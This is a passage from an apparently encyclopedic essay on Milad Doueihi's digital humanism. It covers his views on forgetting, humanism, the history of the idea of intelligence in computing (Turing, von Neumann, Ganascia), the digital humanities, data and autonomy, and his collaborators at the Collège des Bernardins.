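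He finds Doueihi's reply in the fourth chapter, "The forgetting of forgetting". Digital systems are meant to remember everything, but Doueihi follows Nietzsche in thinking that people need to forget in order to see things differently or make anything new. This seems to contradict the 2008 book, in which Doueihi worried about how much digital archives lose. He resolves most of the contradiction in *Digital Dark Age*, an interview from his time at Laval, where he says that forgetting is conceivable in digital culture only as a technical failure. An unreadable floppy disk is a loss that nobody wanted, whereas the forgetting he values lets a person start again.

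His model for this comes from "The Variable Man", a science-fiction story by Philip K. Dick. Computers on a future Earth calculate the odds of winning a war, but they can't account for a repairman who arrives by accident from 1913. For Doueihi, the variable man is the unpredictable factor that enters a closed system and changes it.

This answers only part of the objection. Forgetting may free people from inherited categories, but it gives them no standard for judging the new ones. Dick's repairman can upset the system because he comes from another century, so the story assumes the outside position that Vitali Rosati was asking about. Doueihi has a better reply in his own practice as a historian. Someone who knows what friendship, authorship or reading meant before the digital can compare those meanings with today's without standing outside all culture.

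Vitali Rosati adds his own argument that digital memory only appears to take in everything. It selects separate items from a continuous reality, so it misses a good deal. If he is right, digital culture is less total than Doueihi describes, and there is more room for criticism.

### Does humanism need a fixed human essence?

In an interview for *L'Humanité dimanche*, Etre raised a different objection, asking Doueihi whether "humanism" was the right word, since it seems to imply a stable human essence while digital culture values mobility and change. The interview's headline quotes Doueihi describing digital humanism as an attempt to identify what can be kept of classical humanism. That implies dropping some of it, but leaves open whether to keep the idea of a fixed essence.

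If humanism has already taken three forms, each with a different object, as Doueihi describes in the 2011 chapter, the word can apply to a fourth. He also adopts the software developer Tim Bray's remark that we should stop talking about "users" and simply say "humans". Vitali Rosati takes this to mean that digital technology is now part of what makes us human, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed human essence.

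Yet Doueihi doesn't entirely give up the idea of human nature. He writes that shaping space, and turning it into somewhere to live together, seems to be part of what is distinctive about human beings. This defines human nature only as a capacity whose results can vary enormously, so it leaves room for the changes Etre had in mind. It may also be too general to help anyone decide which changes to resist. In another, more practical quotation displayed in the interview, he says that people must take up computation, not abandon it, to resist uniformity and predictability.

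### The origin of the term

Doueihi did not coin "digital humanism", as the dates of Arthur Kroker's essay show. In the 2011 chapter he says only that he has "chosen to name" the fourth humanism this way. In a note he praises Kroker's essay for bringing out the religious, especially Catholic, side of Marshall McLuhan's thinking about technology.

The term "digital humanism" has since acquired another meaning. Computer scientists played a leading part in writing the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which came out of a 2019 workshop in Vienna. The manifesto calls on governments, companies and researchers to shape technology according to human values and needs, whereas Doueihi is more interested in how technology has already changed those values. Recent policy documents usually use the term in the manifesto's sense.

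### Reception

In 2012 Nadeau described both books as landmarks, especially the second, and reported translations into several languages. Jaakko Suominen (2012) reviewed *Digital Cultures* for *Technology and Culture*, a leading journal in the history of technology.

The books have also found readers well outside France and Quebec. In January 2023 Lidam Germaine Bolda defended a master's thesis in philosophy on *Pour un humanisme numérique*, titled *L'humain à l'ère du numérique*, at the University of Yaoundé I in Cameroon. Bolda remarks that philosophers hardly know Doueihi, and reads him alongside Heidegger. The thesis presents the digital as a Western product, with African countries lagging behind, but also as a move towards a "virtual universality" in which everyday practices become global and open to everyone. Doueihi, more cautious, counted universality among the myths of digital culture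 and thought that the digital extended Western values while ending Western supremacy. Bolda's last chapter, on the urgent need for ethical and legal regulation, goes further into policy than Doueihi does in his opening chapter.

The introduction to a recent French book, *Humanités numériques*, places the book in the tradition of digital humanism but treats the hopes of 2011 as out of date. Doueihi was writing when a free and open internet seemed to promise democratic change, and his book appeared in 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings. Since then, the introduction argues, social networks have often turned debate into a way of confirming prejudices, and commercial interests have held back open access to research. The author also says that a considerable part of the text came, directly or indirectly, from prompts to AI systems, and that marking those passages was impossible. In 2006, when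 the examples were blogs and wikis, Doueihi had described the line between author and reader as weakening.

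## The Paris-Sorbonne years: collaborators and the idea of intelligence

In Paris, Doueihi's colleagues included computer scientists and theologians as well as literary scholars. By then he had taken up the question of what the inventors of the computer thought intelligence was, which the 2011 book only touched on. He discussed it most fully in June 2014, while he still held the Laval chair, in a joint interview with the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia.

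### Colleagues and fellow speakers

Ganascia, who is also a philosopher, specialises in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2014 he taught at Université Pierre et Marie Curie and was deputy director of OBVIL, a French state-funded research cluster where his team worked with literary scholars from Paris-Sorbonne. Doueihi's Paris chair was also linked to the cluster. Labex Obvil's *Le numérique* (2017), the programme for a study day on 12 January that year, has both names at the top. It is less clear how closely they worked together. The lists of Doueihi's publications include nothing co-written with Ganascia.

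Stephan-Eloise Gras, who interviewed them both in 2014, was a postdoctoral researcher at Doueihi's chair by January 2017 and spoke at the study day.

Doueihi's clearest collaboration was with Frédéric Louzeau, a philosopher and theologian who first trained as an engineer. According to Collège des Bernardins' *Frédéric Louzeau*, he directed the research centre of the Collège, a Catholic institution for study and debate in Paris, from 2014 to 2020. Doueihi and Louzeau's 60-page *Du matérialisme numérique* (2017) opened a series from the Collège's research chair, "L'humain au défi du numérique" ("The human being and the challenge of the digital").

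Doueihi probably shared that chair. In *Speaking on Digital Cultures at Collège des Bernardins in Paris* (2017), a speaker at one of the chair's conferences connects it with Doueihi's work. He appears as "co-holder" in an announcement in UP' Magazine, but the announcement merges that title with the title of his Sorbonne chair. Louzeau may have been the other holder, though this is not stated in either source.

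The chair's events covered topics that Doueihi had written about. Collège des Bernardins' *Habiter* (2015) summarises a May 2015 seminar where the sociologist Francis Jauréguiberry and the geographer Luc Gwiazdzinski discussed what it means to inhabit a city when phones constantly supply information about it. Jauréguiberry worried about the loss of anonymity and raised the idea of a right to disappear. Gwiazdzinski asked whether anyone can inhabit a code. The 2017 conference dealt with digital culture in Asia and the Middle East, and with alternatives to Google and Facebook.

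Doueihi also worked with Gemma Serrano, a theologian at the Collège. UP' Magazine announced two public conversations between them on the digital body, for Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 March. They planned to discuss whether the body is becoming a supplier of data or an interface, starting from the French thinker Jacques Ellul's idea that technology wounds the body. The announcement gives no year, but the weekdays and Serrano's title fit 2020. If so, the second probably didn't take place as planned, because France's first Covid lockdown began on 17 March.

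Maurizio Ferraris, a philosopher from Turin, spoke at the January 2017 study day, as did Doueihi, but there is no evidence that they worked together beyond that. The same is true of three other speakers: Nicole Dewandre of the European Commission, Tobias Matzner of the New School in New York, and Jessica Feldman, then a doctoral student at New York University.

### The study day on Arendt

The organisers of the study day asked whether the digital is a "crisis of culture", a phrase they took from the French title of Hannah Arendt's *Between Past and Future*. Arendt begins that book with a line by the poet René Char about an inheritance left with no testament. She meant that people still have a past, but no tradition tells them what to keep or how to use it.

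The organisers thought digital life had put people in a similar position. They borrowed Doueihi's image of a "great digital conversion" and suggested that algorithms might transform education and taste. Ferraris spoke about whether the web leads to "post-truth" or to "new realism", his name for the view that reality does not depend on how we interpret it. Doueihi called his own talk "L'empire en filigrane", roughly "Empire between the lines", but nothing more is known of what he said.

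The programme also mentions "digital materialism" as a position to set beside new realism, but doesn't define it. The library record for Doueihi's book with Louzeau lists only broad subjects, such as humanism and the digital society. The best clue to the term's meaning is Doueihi's remark, displayed in Etre's interview with him in *L'Humanité dimanche*, that digital materialism is a new form of the historical materialism of Marx's time.

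Historical materialism is Marx's theory that the way a society produces what it needs shapes its laws, politics and ideas. A digital version might give formats, platforms and computation a similar role today, which would fit the importance Doueihi gave to file formats in 2011. But this is a reconstruction from one sentence, in a weekly with communist roots whose readers would have cared about the comparison with Marx. It is also unclear from the sentence whether he was recommending digital materialism as a method or describing an outlook he saw around him. Other French scholars use the phrase more narrowly, for research on the physical and technical properties of hardware and software.

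### Intelligence as a founding myth

In the 2014 interview, Gras asked Doueihi how his research on AI related to the myths of digital culture he had described in 2011. Doueihi replied that one has to begin with intelligence, and that intelligence, not artificial intelligence, is "one of the founding myths" of computing. For a historian of religions, a founding myth is a story that a group tells about its origins, and it can influence the group whether or not it is true, so he probably didn't mean that intelligence is unreal.

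Doueihi was rereading the early texts of Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, whom he called the "four musketeers". Shannon founded information theory, and Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Doueihi wanted to find out what each of the four assumed about intelligence, openly or not. He thought these assumptions had made the first computer possible and had then shaped the science and its reception.

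The dates support his view that people connected computers with intelligence before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Ganascia traces the term to 1955, about ten years after the first electronic computers. By then Turing had asked whether machines could think, and von Neumann had compared the parts of a computer to neurons. The claim that ideas about intelligence made the first computer possible is weaker. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the earliest electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and Turing devised his theoretical machine of 1936 to solve a problem in mathematical logic. Ideas about intelligence may have influenced how people explained computers more than why they built them.

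### Ganascia's history of the field

In Ganascia's account, the young mathematician John McCarthy wanted to create a new discipline. He joined Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nicholas Rochester of IBM in proposing a summer school on "artificial intelligence", which took place in 1956. Ganascia says they wanted to study intelligence by artificial means, not to reproduce it. They thought they could divide intelligence into separate aspects and have a machine reproduce each one. The public soon took the name to mean rebuilding intelligence as a whole.

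He considers this programme less ambitious than cybernetics, which looked for general laws and, in Wiener's case, included a kind of theory of government. He also thinks AI was both a scientific project and a fiction from the start. Minsky loved science fiction, and McCarthy wrote a short story.

Ganascia is a little too kind to the founders. Their proposal also spoke of machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves, so the public didn't misunderstand them completely. He also gets some facts wrong. The founders applied to the Rockefeller Foundation, not the National Science Foundation. Hippolyte Taine's *De l'intelligence*, which he cites as a precedent, came out in 1870, not 1892. And he says that none of Doueihi's four musketeers worked on artificial intelligence, although he has just named one of them, Shannon, among those who proposed the field.

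His most useful point for Doueihi is that the founders of AI could start the field without defining intelligence. If they never defined it, they must have relied on some existing idea of it, and Doueihi's project was to identify that idea.

When the conversation turned to scientists and war, Doueihi mistakenly said that Wiener, unlike von Neumann, had always refused to take part in military projects. Wiener spent part of the Second World War working out how to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. He refused such work after the war and explained why in a public letter in 1947. Von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb and continued to advise the military, so the contrast is fair for the later period. The mistake matters because the wartime research helped Wiener develop cybernetics, and so has to be part of any history of the idea of intelligence in computing.

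### Is computing a technique?

The French word *technique* covers tools, skills, and technology as a general force in society. Doueihi thinks French philosophers have discussed it metaphysically. He mentions Ellul, who wrote about technical systems and the autonomy of machines, Gilbert Simondon, who asked what kind of existence technical objects have, and Bruno Latour, who thought technology and morality were inseparable. Early in the interview, Doueihi asks whether computing has made the word inadequate. By the end he states that computing "is not a technique", specifying that he means computing and not the digital.

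He gives only part of an argument for this. He says algorithms raise the problem of how autonomy relates to automation. An automatic machine carries out steps without anyone's help, whereas an autonomous one would in some sense set its own rules. A lift is automatic, but a video recommendation system that keeps adjusting to what viewers watch is harder to classify, because its designers may not be able to predict what it will promote. Doueihi calls the autonomy of software a political and ethical question as well as a technical one.

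That is a good reason to study algorithms closely, but it doesn't show that computing falls outside the French tradition. Ellul had already made autonomy central to his account of technology. As Lingua, Serrano and colleagues (2024) explain in an editorial on digital humanism, Simondon even saw cybernetics as a new form of humanism, because it could let people judge and rebuild complex systems instead of being subject to them. Doueihi himself had earlier called the digital a "technique" that has become a culture, in the 2011 sentence that Gras quotes to him.

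### The brain's results and the brain's language

Doueihi's most interesting claim is about the end of von Neumann's short book *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958. Doueihi thinks von Neumann doubted that computing could give us access to the language of the brain. People expect it to, Doueihi says, because computing is partly mathematical and they assume mathematics is universal. On his reading, computing is a kind of "short code" that can reach the same results as the brain but never its language.

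A short code, in von Neumann's sense, is a set of instructions that makes one machine behave like another. Turing had shown that this was possible. The first machine needs a coded description of how the second works, and follows that description step by step.

Von Neumann observed that nerves seem to transmit quantities through the frequency of their pulses, which is very imprecise by a computer's standards. In a long calculation, where each step depends on the last, small errors would build up and ruin the result. Yet the brain works reliably, so he concluded that it must use a different kind of procedure, with fewer successive steps. He suggested that the mathematics people consciously use may be like a short code, a secondary language built on the one the nervous system uses.

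So Doueihi has changed the argument. For von Neumann, the short code was human mathematics, while for Doueihi it is computing. The change is reasonable, since people designed computers using that mathematics. But "never" goes further than von Neumann did, and the idea of a short code counts against it. If scientists discovered the brain's procedure and could describe it as a computation, Turing's result implies that a computer with enough memory could follow it. To defend "never", Doueihi would have to argue that nobody can discover the procedure or that it isn't a computation.

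His claim is about how a machine reaches a result, so better performance by machines does not refute it. A pocket calculator and a child who has learned the times tables both get 56 for seven times eight, but that doesn't show they work the same way. The same applies to a program that proves theorems better than any mathematician. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare what happens inside the program with what happens inside a brain.

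Neural networks make that comparison less one-sided than it was in the 1950s. They descend from a simplified model of nerve cells that, as Ganascia mentions, dates from 1943. They also do much imprecise work in parallel, so they are closer to von Neumann's picture of the brain than the computers of his day were. But this resemblance doesn't show that a network uses the brain's language.

Doueihi wanted to use the argument to question whether there is a single, universal "computational rationality". He attributes the phrase to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, though her best-known term is "computational thinking". Wing argued that everyone, not only programmers, should learn to approach problems as computer scientists do. Her recommendation is weaker if computing is only one way of reaching results.

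### Turing or Busa?

Doueihi prefers to begin the history of the digital humanities with Turing. Histories of the field usually begin with Roberto Busa, an Italian Jesuit who started using IBM's punched-card machines in the late 1940s to index the works of Thomas Aquinas. Doueihi thinks Busa's story encourages scholars to treat computing as a set of tools, whereas Turing combined a philosophical and a literary outlook in his idea of a machine that could learn and think.

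Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence gives Doueihi some support. Turing imagines an examiner who asks an unseen respondent to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and another who questions a respondent about a line of Shakespeare. He also answers the theological objection that only beings with immortal souls can think. But Doueihi goes too far when he says Turing was the only person of the time to connect literature and computing. Busa was doing it in his own way, and in 1952 Christopher Strachey programmed a computer at Manchester to compose love letters.

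Busa is the better ancestor for explaining what most digital humanists do, which is prepare and search texts by machine, but Turing is more useful for the questions Doueihi wants them to ask. Doueihi offers no evidence that the early practitioners got their ideas from Turing, so his case for Turing is more a proposal for what the field should become than a history of it.

Ganascia largely shares the aim. He wants the digital humanities to produce what he calls "operators of interpretation", not just instruments for studying texts. He says natural scientists gather many cases under a general hypothesis, while scholars of culture study a particular case because it is exemplary.

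Doueihi adds that the humanities should stop imitating the objectivity of the natural sciences. His example is Wikipedia, whose articles depend on consensus. He thinks this works remarkably well for physics and chemistry but produces few excellent articles in his own subjects, where scholars don't usually seek agreement. This is a little unfair, since Wikipedia's editors can agree on how to describe a dispute without settling it. But such an article can't argue for one side, as a good humanities essay does.

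### Data, location and human autonomy

By May 2016, when Doueihi spoke to the University of Geneva's newspaper before a lecture there, he was more concerned with the autonomy of people than that of algorithms. In UNIGE's *La voix, la peau sont devenues des interfaces numériques* (2016), he names the two most significant developments of the time as data collection on a huge scale and location tracking, which also feeds platforms' recommendation systems.

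Together they help produce what he calls a "polyphonic" digital identity, which a person contributes to but does not create alone. It consists of profiles the person wrote, traces they left and data that others collected. Recommendations then influence what the person does next. Someone who often walks past a gym, for example, may start to see advertisements for it, click on one, and so become a person "interested in fitness".

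He thinks the result varies from place to place. He says people in Korea, China, Japan, India and Brazil use fairly similar tools but inhabit digital space differently, especially where privacy is concerned. Habits do differ, but China is a poor example of similar tools, since its government blocks Google and Facebook and most people there use Chinese platforms.

When asked whether anything can escape digitisation, Doueihi said he didn't know but hoped that forgetting would, since a person can forget an event for twenty years and then suddenly remember it. He also expected people to find more ways of disconnecting, withdrawing or working around digital systems as those systems spread. At the Bernardins seminar a year earlier, Jauréguiberry had said that disconnecting is difficult because people now have to justify it.

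This seems to conflict with his advice in *L'Humanité dimanche* that same week not to abandon computation, but the two are compatible if disconnecting means taking a break. Permanent withdrawal would protect people less than they might hope, because platforms also get information about them from their friends' data, and it would leave the design of the systems to others. In Geneva he concluded only that new technologies are reshaping human beings, and that understanding how can help people negotiate, individually and together, a way to keep "a certain form of autonomy". He didn't say what laws or technical safeguards that would take.

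### The missing book and generative AI

The book on intelligence that Doueihi was preparing in 2014 was apparently never published, since it isn't in any later list of his works. The 2017 book with Louzeau has a different title and is very short, so it is unlikely to be the same project.

Others at the Collège des Bernardins have continued the work on AI. Lingua and colleagues say that its department of digital humanism, which Serrano and Graziano Lingua direct, follows and expands Doueihi's ideas. Its researchers have studied how AI systems affect the rule of law and people's freedom to decide for themselves. In April 2025, Serrano and Alessandro De Cesaris introduced a study day there on AI and language (announced in Fabula's *Retour à Babel*, 2025). One speaker, Laura Gorrieri, argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not speakers.

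Doueihi has no known public statements from 2022 or later on generative AI. His views on AI safety and regulation are therefore unknown, and they cannot be inferred from the work of his former colleagues.
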